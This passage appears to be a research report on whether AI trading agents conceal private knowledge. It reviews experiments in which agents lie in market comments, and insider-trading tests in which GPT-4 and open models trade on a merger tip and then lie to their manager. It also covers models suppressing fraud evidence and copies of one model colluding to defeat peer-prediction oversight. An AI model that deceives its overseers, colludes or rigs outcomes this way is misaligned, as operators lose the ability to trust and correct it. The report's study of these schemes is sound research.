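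Before settlement, the operator of a market-making program could train a copy in a simulated market without informed customers and compare the two programs' spreads. The difference would be a rough estimate of how much of the original's spread is due to adverse selection. It would probably be an underestimate, because in Colliard and colleagues' experiments the programs added a smaller markup when customers were informed.

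## Do language-model agents hide what they know when they trade?

Unlike the trading programs in the previous section, language-model agents, which run on models such as GPT and Claude, bring general knowledge to a market and can write about what they are doing. They can therefore hide information in their messages as well as their orders. In experiments, the agents often withheld information and lied in their messages but seldom disguised their orders. They also often could not work out what other agents knew, so prices failed to reflect information the agents collectively held.

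### Three agents who each know part of the answer

Galanis gave three agents private information and had them trade under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). The contract paid £1 if a company's profits exceeded a target. Whether they did depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country would pass 1 million, and each fact was equally likely to be Yes or No. The agents knew how the facts determined the answer, and their combined information was always enough to work it out. They took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each agent traded one, two or three times.

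The market had four versions. The last column of the table shows the price after each agent's first trade if all agents trade honestly and draw the right conclusions from earlier prices.

| Version | What each agent knows | Contract pays if | Actual facts | Honest prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 75p, £1, £1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 25p, 50p, 0 |
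| Hard | One fact | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 25p, 50p, £1 |
| Very hard | The two facts the other versions give to the other agents | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 50p, 50p, 0 |

In the hard version, the first agent knows its fact is Yes, so there is a 25% chance that the other two are as well. If its fact were No, it would push the price to zero. The second agent can therefore infer from a price of 25p that the first fact is Yes, and the third agent can infer from a price of 50p that the first two are.

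The very hard version requires agents to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first agent knows that the second and third facts are Yes. The contract then pays only if the first fact is No, so the agent sets the price at 50p. It would have set the price at zero if both facts it knew were No, so everyone learns that at least one of those two facts is Yes.

The second agent knows the first and third facts, and it also leaves the price at 50p. If the third fact were No, this agent could have worked out that the second was Yes, and would have known what the contract was worth. It didn't move the price, so the third fact must be Yes. The third agent already knows that the first two are Yes, so it can conclude that the contract is worthless.

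This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people deduce the colour of their own hats from what others fail to say. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked them about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it in the market.

### Prices revealed what one agent knew alone

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from the small open model Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Flash. In the median market, the final price implied a probability of nearly 100% for the right answer in the easy and medium versions, 73% in the hard version and 50% in the very hard one. In another 1,728 markets, the agents first read a summary of what had happened in the earlier ones, but this did not detectably improve accuracy.

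In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment in 576 markets with three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market is right if its final price was within 10p of the contract's true value, and confidently wrong if it was within 10p of the opposite value.

| Version | Right, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
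| Easy | 69% | 81% | 6% | 0% |
| Medium | 69% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% | 26% | 19% |
| Very hard | 19% | 17% | 30% | 10% |

The stronger models were no better at finding the answer in the very hard version, but they made fewer confident mistakes. Two thirds of those markets ended near 50p, up from 38% in January.

The medium and hard versions have the same payment rule, and each agent knows one fact in both. But in the medium version the third agent knows that its fact is No, which settles the question on its own. The April models got every medium market right and only about half of the hard ones. Prices therefore reflected what one agent knew outright much better than what followed only from combining several agents' information.

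Newer models may not fail in the very hard version, because the April models had already improved in the other three. Galanis did not use several models that Anthropic's safety tests cover, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Claude Mythos Preview, and companies have released stronger models since.

Order flow can expose hidden knowledge only if someone can infer that knowledge from it. If the very hard market opens at 50p, the first two agents have no reason to trade, so an observer has nothing to measure, as in the earlier two-bit example. If the third agent then misses the inference, the price stays at 50p even though the three agents jointly know that the contract is worthless. An observer who reasoned better than the agents could find the answer, but would need to know which facts each agent had received.

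A screen that picks out informed traders by their profits would also have missed most of these agents. Every agent had real private information, and if they had all traded honestly and reasoned correctly, they would have made an average of £25 each. In the January markets they lost an average of £46. After adjusting for other differences, Galanis estimated that the first agent lost about £58, the second lost about £100 and the third made about £20.

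### What agents wrote and what they traded

In half of the market configurations, agents could post public comments. Every agent also wrote a private explanation of each trade, which only that agent could read on its later turns. Galanis compared the public comments with the private explanations to see what the agents withheld.

In the markets that allowed comments, private messages averaged 84 words, compared with 40 for public ones. Private messages were longer on average in 99% of these markets, and Galanis counts this difference as withholding information. Length is a crude measure, because an agent needs more words to work out a trade than to comment on it. Galanis therefore also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public comment revealed the agent's private fact, avoided it or stated the opposite.

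One honest comment could have solved the very hard version, because if the first agent had announced its two facts, both of the others would have known all three. Yet allowing comments did not improve accuracy on average, so either the agents did not share what they knew or the others did not use it.

Agents that had read the summary of earlier results had about 2.4 times the odds of writing a comment that fell into a less honest category. These markets ran later, so something else may have contributed. The summary included the finding that comments had no effect on accuracy, which may have removed a reason to share.

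The timing of the honest comments suggests that the agents did not plan ahead. If they had, each would have become more open at its last trade, when it had nothing left to protect. In a nine-round market, those trades come in rounds 7, 8 and 9. But the first two agents were not significantly more open in rounds 7 and 8 than in round 1.

Comments became more honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9. In nine-round markets, the odds that a comment hid or misstated a fact were 46% lower in round 6 than in round 1, although the agent trading in round 6 would trade again in round 9. Galanis suggests that the agents treated these rounds as possible endings of the market, because some markets lasted three or six rounds. Another possible explanation is that the third agent, which always trades in these rounds, was more open than the others. Neither explanation involves an agent planning around its own last trade.

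The agents' trades were more honest than their comments. In the longer markets, the three facts are independent and together determine the answer, so the agents had a reason to bluff, like Alice in the two-coin market. But in the easy and medium versions, the more capable teams stayed close to the honest prices. Telling agents to maximise their profits over all rounds and to consider how their trades would affect others' beliefs did not change accuracy or the honesty of their comments.

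Galanis notes that the experiment can't show whether agents were unable or unwilling to carry out a more deceptive strategy. A model that plans better might bluff with its trades, which these agents did not do.

### Agents that ignore each other's orders

Other experiments help explain why the agents learned so little from prices. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, using language models in place of the professionals.

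An asset starts with a price of 50. There is a 15% chance of news that makes it worth either 0 or 100. If there is news, 95% of traders receive a private signal about its direction, and the rest trade at random. The signal is right 70% of the time. If there is no news, everyone trades at random. A trader who receives a signal knows that there is news, but can't tell which of the earlier orders came from informed traders. The market maker doesn't know whether there is any news, so the price moves slowly.

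This slow adjustment sometimes makes it profitable to ignore one's own signal and follow other traders, which economists call herding. In one case, four of the first six traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price had risen to 62. Given those orders, the asset's expected value was 83 even for a trader with a bad signal, so the right choice was to buy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

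The AI agents followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. They never herded, although herding would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding would be profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions.

This habit makes individual orders easier to interpret, because an order reveals the agent's signal when the agent ignores the crowd, but not when it follows the crowd.

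The direction of an order can still be misleading. In a second version of the experiment, everyone knew that there was news and that all traders were informed, so the price rose faster. An agent that ignored earlier orders valued the asset at 70 at most, even with a good signal, so it would sell once the price passed 70, whatever its signal was. In this version, agents traded against the market regardless of their signal in about 9% of decisions.

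The colours used to label the signals also affected how agents traded. When red meant good news and green meant bad, agents traded the wrong way on both signals in 25% of decisions, but with the usual colours they never did. An observer who saw an informed agent sell on good news might suspect a bluff, even if the agent had only misread its information.

Hansen and Lee used models that are now old: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. The finding that agents rely too much on their own information fits Galanis's results with the April 2026 models. But an agent that a firm has tuned for trading might behave more like the agents that received instructions on herding.

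### One-sided orders from a shared mistake

Agents that don't copy each other can still trade in the same direction, because similar models make similar mistakes. Begin and colleagues had ten copies of the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on factual questions in an LMSR market. If one copy got a question wrong, the others usually did too, with a correlation of 0.70 between their errors. Copies of four small models that had answered separately showed a similar correlation, 0.68, so the agents were not just following the market price.

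Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.70, the effective number of agents is about 1.4, so adding more copies barely helps. Markets with 5 to 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, while an agent working alone was right 70% of the time.

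These shared errors can look like hidden knowledge. Suppose ten uninformed agents each buy or sell one contract, and their orders have the same 0.7 correlation as these errors. The variance of their net order flow is 1 + 9 × 0.7, or 7.3, times what it would be if they traded independently. In Kyle's one-round model, about six competing insiders would raise the variance by the same factor. An observer who assumed the ten agents were independent would mistake the extra variance for strong evidence of informed trading.

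A run of orders in one direction is also weaker evidence of an insider. In the earlier market-maker example, five buys in a row raised the chance that an insider was present from 10% to 30%. That calculation assumed that uninformed traders acted independently, so they would produce five buys only about 3% of the time. If their orders have a correlation of 0.7, that figure rises to about 35% under a standard model of correlated choices. The same five buys would then lower the chance of an insider from 10% to about 7%, because an insider would sometimes have traded against the crowd.

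Prices can also drift when no trader has private information. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), twenty copies of a model traded an asset that was always worth 14, which every trader could calculate from the instructions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the price typically stayed within 1 of that value. With Grok-2 it rose and then crashed, and with GPT-3.5 it kept rising. The same problem occurs with human traders, whose markets strayed much further.

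Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Different models still made some of the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.40. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be in an ordinary market.

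One possible check is to give a different model the same public information and see whether it would place the same trades. If it would, the orders can be explained without hidden knowledge. If it wouldn't, the traders may have private information or share a mistake that the other model avoids. Settlement results over many contracts help distinguish these cases, because the traders would make money from real information but lose it from a shared mistake.

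### Trading on a tip and lying about it

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether a language model will hide inside information. They gave GPT-4 the role of an automated investment manager in a simulated firm, put it under pressure to perform, and gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) recounts that the model knew the company disapproved of insider trading but bought the shares anyway, and consistently hid its real reason when it reported to its manager.

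Newer models still do this. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario on seven open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They varied the kind of pressure and the instructions, which ranged from emphasising ethics to putting profit ahead of almost everything else. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or hide it. They also compared an agent working alone with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported it.

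Single agents traded on the tip in 35% of runs, and teams did in 68%. Single agents lied in their reports and kept lying under direct questioning in 31% of all runs, and teams did in 62%. Among only the runs where agents made the trade, those rates were 88% and 91%, so working in a team mainly made agents more likely to trade on the tip.

In one example, the manager asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had known about the merger in advance. The model reasoned privately that it had to conceal the tip, then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity.

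Training can change this behaviour considerably. After Onyame and colleagues trained the models on examples of honest answers unrelated to insider trading, persistent lying by teams fell from 62% of runs to 30%. A further training method reduced it from 80% to 3% in one high-pressure setting with ethical instructions. A result for one model may therefore be weak evidence about another, or about the same model after more training.

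*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) questions what such tests prove. The prompt supplies the character, its goal and the pressure, so the model may be continuing a story rather than pursuing a deceptive aim of its own. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a false answer may be one to which the model assigned a lower probability than the truth.

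Shkolnikov avoided the second problem by measuring which answer two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, favoured before any random choice. Both leaned more towards denying the tip when the manager did not know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This suggests the chance to mislead someone affects the answer, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. Telling the models to hide the source had a larger effect than only giving them a motive to hide it, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

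Where the deception came from matters for judging the model, but it matters less to a market observer, who only needs to know whether the trade depended on the tip.

These reruns used open models of modest size, so they don't show what the strongest current models would do with a tip. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) tested 16 recent models in a related scenario about company fraud and violence rather than trading. Most chose to suppress the evidence to protect the company's profits, though some resisted and behaved appropriately.

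The insider-trading tests also can't show whether an agent would hide its orders from a market maker. In Onyame and colleagues' version, the researchers wrote all the market data in advance, so a large order would not have moved the price and the agent had nothing to gain by splitting it up. The lies were in the report to the manager, and spreads and measures of price impact could not detect them there. The agent's operator could check the report against the agent's logs and private reasoning, but Shkolnikov warns that a model's written explanation does not always give the real cause of what it did.

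## Could a market draw the truth out of AI agents that have reasons to hide it?

The agents in the insider-trading tests had a reason to lie to their manager and earned nothing for being honest. A market can pay an agent for revealing what it knows. The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), for example, rewards traders for moving the price towards the right answer. But the LMSR can't pay anyone until the question settles, and some questions people want to ask an AI system, such as whether its plan is safe, may settle too late or never. Two proposed schemes avoid this problem. One trains a model to predict what a person will believe after hearing all the arguments, and the other scores each agent's answer by how well it predicts other agents' answers.

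### Predicting what a person will conclude

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a scheme called AI safety via market making. One model, the maker, predicts the probability that a person will end up answering yes to a question. A second model, the adversary, writes arguments and earns more reward the further each one moves the maker's prediction. After reading all the arguments, the person gives a final probability, and training penalises the maker for every prediction that was far from that probability.

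*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that shows why the scheme needs several rounds. An event seems to have a 10% chance. One fact raises the estimate to 40%, but a second fact puts the first in context and lowers it to 20%. An agent paid once, for the size of the change, reveals only the first fact.

In Hubinger's scheme, the adversary can earn 30 points by revealing the first fact and another 20 for the second. The person then settles on 20%. With enough training, the maker learns to predict 20% at the start because it anticipates both arguments. The developers then discard the adversary and question only the maker. If no argument can move the maker's prediction, that prediction should match what the person would believe after hearing everything relevant.

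The adversary must care only about its next reward. If it planned ahead, it might collect rewards for weaker arguments first and save a decisive one for last, since nothing would move the prediction after that.

There may also be no stable prediction. If the maker always predicts the person's final belief correctly, no argument moves that belief away from the prediction, and the adversary earns nothing. The adversary could do better by choosing its arguments at random, because the maker couldn't then predict which ones the person will hear.

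Even a stable prediction can be wrong, because the maker predicts what a person will believe, and that person may find a false argument more convincing than every reply to it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a related failure in their own version of the scheme. It pays for each argument according to how much it improved the person's decision, judged by everything the person knows at the end. If an agent has a true claim that anyone can rebut cheaply, and answering the rebuttal would cost 100 times what the right decision is worth, the agent keeps the claim to itself, although it is not trying to deceive anyone.

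### A test with language models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. One copy of a model answered a question and gave a probability. A second copy wrote an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, and the first reconsidered. The two copies repeated this until the first had given ten judgements or its last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of each other.

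The Qwen models' final answers were on average 6% to 10% more accurate than their first answers, depending on the question set. The other families gained less. The average change ranged from a 1% fall to a 3% rise for the GPT models and from a 1% fall to a 5% rise for the Llama models. One open GPT model became less accurate on four of the five question sets.

We can learn little about hidden knowledge from these gains, because the same model played both roles and the trader knew nothing that the maker didn't. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both took part in good faith. They prompted the models to play the two roles instead of training them with Hubinger's rewards, and no person gave a final answer. Since they compared each final answer with the model's first attempt, some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question, regardless of what the trader wrote.

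Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that a judge who believes everything an AI model tells her will be accurate as long as the model is usually truthful, even though she gives it no reason to stay truthful.

One proposed measure is how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. Suppose the judge ends up 80% confident in a true answer when the agent defends it, and 60% confident in a false answer when the agent defends that. The advantage of truth is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29. In a small test with 100 questions, this advantage was largest when two models argued opposite sides in front of the judge. It was smaller when the judge questioned a single model than when she heard no arguments. The test did not include market making, so it is unknown how large an advantage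 market making gives to the truth.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction needs neither a settled question nor a person's verdict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several agents answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one agent's answer is before and after it sees another agent's answer. The second agent's score is:

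score = ln(probability after) − ln(probability before)

An answer scores 0.41 if it raises the expert's probability for a peer's answer from 40% to 60%, and −0.69 if it lowers that probability from 40% to 20%. The LMSR's payment has the same form, but it uses the probability of the actual outcome, whereas peer prediction uses the probability of another agent's answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that when everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any agent more on average. If starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately the best policy as long as the pool of agents and experts is large and diverse enough.

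In their main experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert about one sixtieth of its size, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. It recovered less when they replaced the scores with another model's direct opinion of each answer, even though that judge had 7 billion parameters.

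A weak expert was often better than a strong one. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on what it reads, and its predictions improve a lot with an honest answer and worsen a lot with a deceptive one. The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Picking the wrong expert would therefore reward wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest first testing possible experts on a few questions with known answers.

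Reliability varied by subject too. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

A more basic problem with peer prediction is that it can penalize an agent for revealing a secret that only it knows. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a peer will answer no. The expert raises that estimate to 80% if the agent answers no and lowers it to 30% if the agent answers yes. The agent has seen a confidential memo showing that the answer is yes, but its peers haven't, so it expects them to answer no. If they do, the agent scores −0.69 under the formula for telling the truth and 0.29 for giving the same wrong answer as its peers.

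The equilibrium proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each agent's only private information is its own answer. An agent that could write freely might avoid the loss by explaining both what the memo shows and why others would get the question wrong. But the score rewards the prediction about the others, which the agent could make without mentioning the memo.

### Which schemes have a spread?

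Neither scheme has buying and selling prices, so an observer cannot look for a widening spread. The table compares both schemes with the two kinds of market maker from earlier sections.

| Scheme | What decides the payment | Bid-ask spread | What a change in price or prediction reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker that learns from orders | How the event turns out | Widens when the maker suspects informed trading | How much the maker thinks an order reveals |
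| LMSR | How the event turns out | Set by a formula | The size of the trade |
| AI safety via market making | What a person finally believes | None | How far an argument changes the predicted belief |
| Peer prediction | What other agents answer | None | How much one answer helps predict another |

Hubinger's scheme has something close to an informative price impact. The maker learns how far to move its price after each argument, much as a human market maker learns from orders, so a large move means the argument contained something the maker had not expected, which could be a hidden fact or a persuasive falsehood. The adversary also has no noise traders to hide among, and it has to put what it knows into words to earn anything.

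### An agent with something else to gain

When a scheme has orders and prices, how they relate to hidden knowledge depends on the agent's behavior. The models start by assuming that the agent wants to profit from its trades. But in a market that uses a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an agent whose owner benefits from a high price may push the price up even when it knows the price should be lower.

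Suppose *b* is 100, the contract trades at 20 cents, and the agent knows that 20% is the right probability. It also gains $1.20 outside the market for every cent by which the final price rises. If it moves the price to *r*, measured in dollars, and nobody trades afterwards, its average payoff is, apart from a constant:

100[0.2 ln *r* + 0.8 ln(1 − *r*)] + 120*r*

The first part is highest at 20 cents, but the whole sum is highest at 50.

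| Final price | Average trading loss | Outside gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 35 cents | $5 | $18 | $13 |
| 50 cents | $19 | $36 | $17 |
| 65 cents | $43 | $54 | $11 |

The agent reports 50% and gives up about $19 in expected trading profit, which the market maker earns, to gain $36. Adverse selection measures detect traders who take money from the maker, so an analyst using them would class this agent as a noise trader or a careless amateur, although it knows exactly what the contract is worth. An observer who assumed the agent wanted trading profit would also infer that its belief was 50% instead of 20%.

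If the price had started at 50 cents, the agent would not have traded. It would have passed up a $19 profit to leave a wrong price in place, and an observer would have had no trade to examine.

One remedy is to make agents, or their owners, disclose what they gain from the price. An observer who knew about the $1.20 could use the formula to work backwards from the 50-cent price to a belief of 20%. How well this works depends on how well the organiser can check the disclosures.

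Another remedy is to raise the stakes. With *b* at 1,000, the same agent would stop at about 22 cents, because moving the price further would cost too much. But in a market that opens at 50 cents, the sponsor's largest possible loss rises from $69 to $693. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes this loss as the cost of gathering information with strong incentives for honesty. The sponsor also has to know roughly how large the agent's outside gain is to tell what stakes are high enough.

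### How long does a false price last?

Other traders might undo the manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a prediction site where people mostly bet with play money. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. Using bets that contained no information, they raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lowered it by 5 points in another. They placed no bets in the third.

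The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at 10 points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. A smaller follow-up, in markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

Prices recovered faster when traders had other evidence. In markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, 47% of the change disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in other markets, though this difference was only weakly significant. Prices also recovered more in markets with an above-average number of traders, where 33% of the change disappeared, compared with 17% in the rest.

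Lasting price impact does not always mean that a trader had information. Bartlett and O'Hara looked for price moves that lasted across five-minute intervals, but nearly all of the effect of Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets remained after an hour. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) gives the classic models' explanation, which is that other traders cannot rule out that someone who places a large order knows something, so a large order can also mislead them.

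Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, used a simulation to ask how much money a manipulator needs. One rich trader always overvalued the contract by 10 percentage points, while 100 others received fairly accurate information about its true value in every round. The rich trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully. Their formula for the lasting error is simple:

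price error = manipulator's share of the money × manipulator's error

When 40% of the money is behind an estimate that is wrong by 10 points, the price is wrong by 4 points. The price recovered more slowly from a shock when the other traders were slow to change their minds or relied almost entirely on the market price for their estimates. The simulated market had no bid-ask spread, so the distortion could not have shown up in one.

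Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on trade sizes or budgets where organisers can enforce them. An operator could get around these limits by running many AI agents, and the limits would also stop an honest agent from fully correcting a badly wrong price.

### Do manipulators attract informed opponents?

Hanson has argued that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he explains that they are in effect noise traders because their orders are unrelated to what the contract is worth. Better-informed traders can win the money that manipulators lose.

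In Kyle's model, extra noise raises the insider's profit without making the price more accurate, because the number of insiders is fixed. But if other people can also find out what the asset is worth, the higher profit gives them a reason to do so, and their trades make the price more accurate.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which traders don't know exactly what price a manipulator wants. They correct for the push they expect, so the manipulator's average target doesn't affect the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate on average, because it increases the reward for becoming informed.

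The laboratory evidence is mixed. Hanson writes in his post that two experiments confirmed the prediction, but *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded manipulators could destroy a market's ability to convey information.

The argument works best when many people could find out the answer. It helps little if only one AI agent has the relevant information, because there are no other informed traders to attract. Outsiders might realise that the agent has a reason to push the price up and sell to correct for it, but that would only return the price to what they already believed, without revealing what the agent knows. Rasooly and Rozzi's results fit this, since prices recovered more when traders had another source of estimates.

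### An agent that stays out of the market

An agent that never trades leaves no orders or profits to examine. Galanis let his agents buy, sell or do nothing at each turn, and an agent that does nothing looks the same whether it has no information or is hiding what it knows.

However, an agent that knows the answer gives up $69 by staying silent when *b* is 100 and the contract trades at 50 cents. It will keep the secret if it values it at more than that. To draw out a secret the agent values at $1,000, the sponsor would have to set *b* at about 1,440 and accept a possible loss of $1,000.

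*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) shows that scoring rules that reward honest one-time forecasts often lead to silence or deception when agents can choose when to speak. Its preferred remedy is discounting, which Chen and colleagues also proposed to deter bluffing for trading profit. If the stakes shrank by 10% each round, the agent that knows the answer could earn $69 in the first round and $62 in the second.

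Discounting gives an agent a reason to trade sooner only if it already intended to trade. It also penalises agents that learn something late. An organiser could instead require every agent to report a probability, but an agent with a secret could repeat the current price.

Developers can train a model on its trading profits or peer prediction scores until it behaves as if it wanted them, which they could not do with human traders. Qiu and colleagues argue for training on peer prediction scores, saying that research on deception usually takes a model's behaviour as given and ignores the rewards that shape it. But training on trading profits requires questions that have settled, and an agent that learned to reveal what it knows about those might still hide knowledge that nobody can check.

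### An agent that can change the outcome

Traders who can influence what they bet on may manipulate it for profit, as some did with Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket. The contracts paid according to the price of Bitcoin at the end of a five-minute period. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after these contracts launched, orders for Bitcoin itself surged at the moment of settlement, and the price then reversed sharply. Some contract holders were trading Bitcoin to push its price to the side that paid them. They made large profits, mostly at the expense of retail customers.

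These people would pass most tests for informed trading, because they bought contracts that paid out and made money from the sellers. In a sense they were informed, because they knew what they were about to do. But in the other market, the price of Bitcoin jumped back after settlement. If they had been trading on real news about Bitcoin, the price change would probably have lasted.

Price impact could also mislead an observer. In Dai and colleagues' model, manipulation makes the Bitcoin market more liquid but its prices less informative.

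The manipulation disappeared when Polymarket began to settle the contracts on the average price over 60 seconds, because moving an average requires trading for longer. It was also largely absent from contracts that lasted 15 minutes. Both remedies are easy to adopt, but traders in the longer contracts have to wait for their money, and an average differs slightly from the price they originally bet on.

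Averaging can't help when the outcome is a single decision. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, who can trade a contract in a market run by a scoring rule and whose votes determine what it pays. If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice predicts his vote and sets a price that reflects the expected outcome. If he is likely enough to trade, she sets a price that lets them vote together and split the profit. In one example, a chance of about 5% that he would trade was enough.

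An AI agent that writes software and also trades on whether the software will pass its tests can decide the outcome, for example by betting on failure and leaving a bug in the code. An organiser could ban agents from trading on their own work. But those agents often know the most about it, so the market would lose some of the information it was meant to collect.

### When nobody can check the answer

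Adverse selection models assume that the facts eventually reveal what a contract is worth. If a panel of judges decides instead, an informed trader makes money by predicting the panel's decision. Suppose a contract pays if the judges find a flaw in a piece of software. An agent that knows of a hidden flaw but expects the judges to miss it will sell. Its trades are profitable and correctly predict the settlement, but an observer who sees it selling will conclude that the software is safe.

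Hubinger's scheme has the same weakness, because the maker predicts a person's belief. If the person will never discover the flaw, the maker's best prediction is that she will call the software safe. The scheme relies on the adversary to point out the flaw, but the adversary will do so only if it knows about the flaw and expects the argument to change her mind.

*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016) proposes using trading fees to pay arbiters, the people who decide a market's outcome. Their pay is set by peer prediction, so each arbiter earns more when their report helps predict the reports of others. But arbiters may also hold contracts, which gives them a reason to report whatever makes those contracts pay. Higher fees or heavier trading bring in more money to reward honesty, but the reward must also be larger when each arbiter could have more at stake. The fees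 also discourage traders from correcting small errors in the price.

AI agents could act as the arbiters, but an arbiter that knew something the others didn't would have the same reason as the agent with the confidential memo to repeat the common answer.

### Traders that are really one agent

In the classic models, an informed trader faces people who want to profit at his expense. Two accounts that run on the same AI model may not be trying to profit from each other. They can make the same mistakes, as the ten copies in Begin and colleagues' experiment did, or learn to hold back together, as Dou and colleagues' trading programs did. If they share a secret and a reason to keep it, an observer may see steady prices and matching answers, as would normally happen if they had nothing to hide.

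Peer prediction is especially vulnerable because it doesn't check answers against outside facts, so a group can agree on a falsehood without being corrected. Qiu and colleagues had four copies of a model answer questions and told some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. Training on the scores in the latter cases would have taught the model to deceive.

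A much smaller expert did better. Any single copy could still raise its score on average by switching from deception to honesty, even when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues call collusion a challenging problem and offer no guarantee against it.

Using models from different developers makes shared mistakes and shared aims less likely. Qiu and colleagues mixed honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, and weak experts could still tell the honest versions from the deceptive ones. But different models can share errors too, and checking more of them takes much more computation. Every expert has to use each answer as a clue to every other answer, so four agents and one expert need 16 comparisons per question, while 20 agents and five experts need 2,000. Even with two agents and one expert, Qiu and colleagues estimate that a run over 37,000 questions takes 20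 to 80 hours of processor time, compared with 10 to 30 hours for having a model judge the answers directly.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a different defence for schemes based on arguments. They would let any number of agents join, because the members of a fixed group could agree to support each other's claims and share the reward. A newcomer could earn a reward by exposing a false claim, which should discourage the group from making one. The defence works only if the newcomer isn't part of the same agreement, which is hard to ensure when every newcomer is another copy of the same model.
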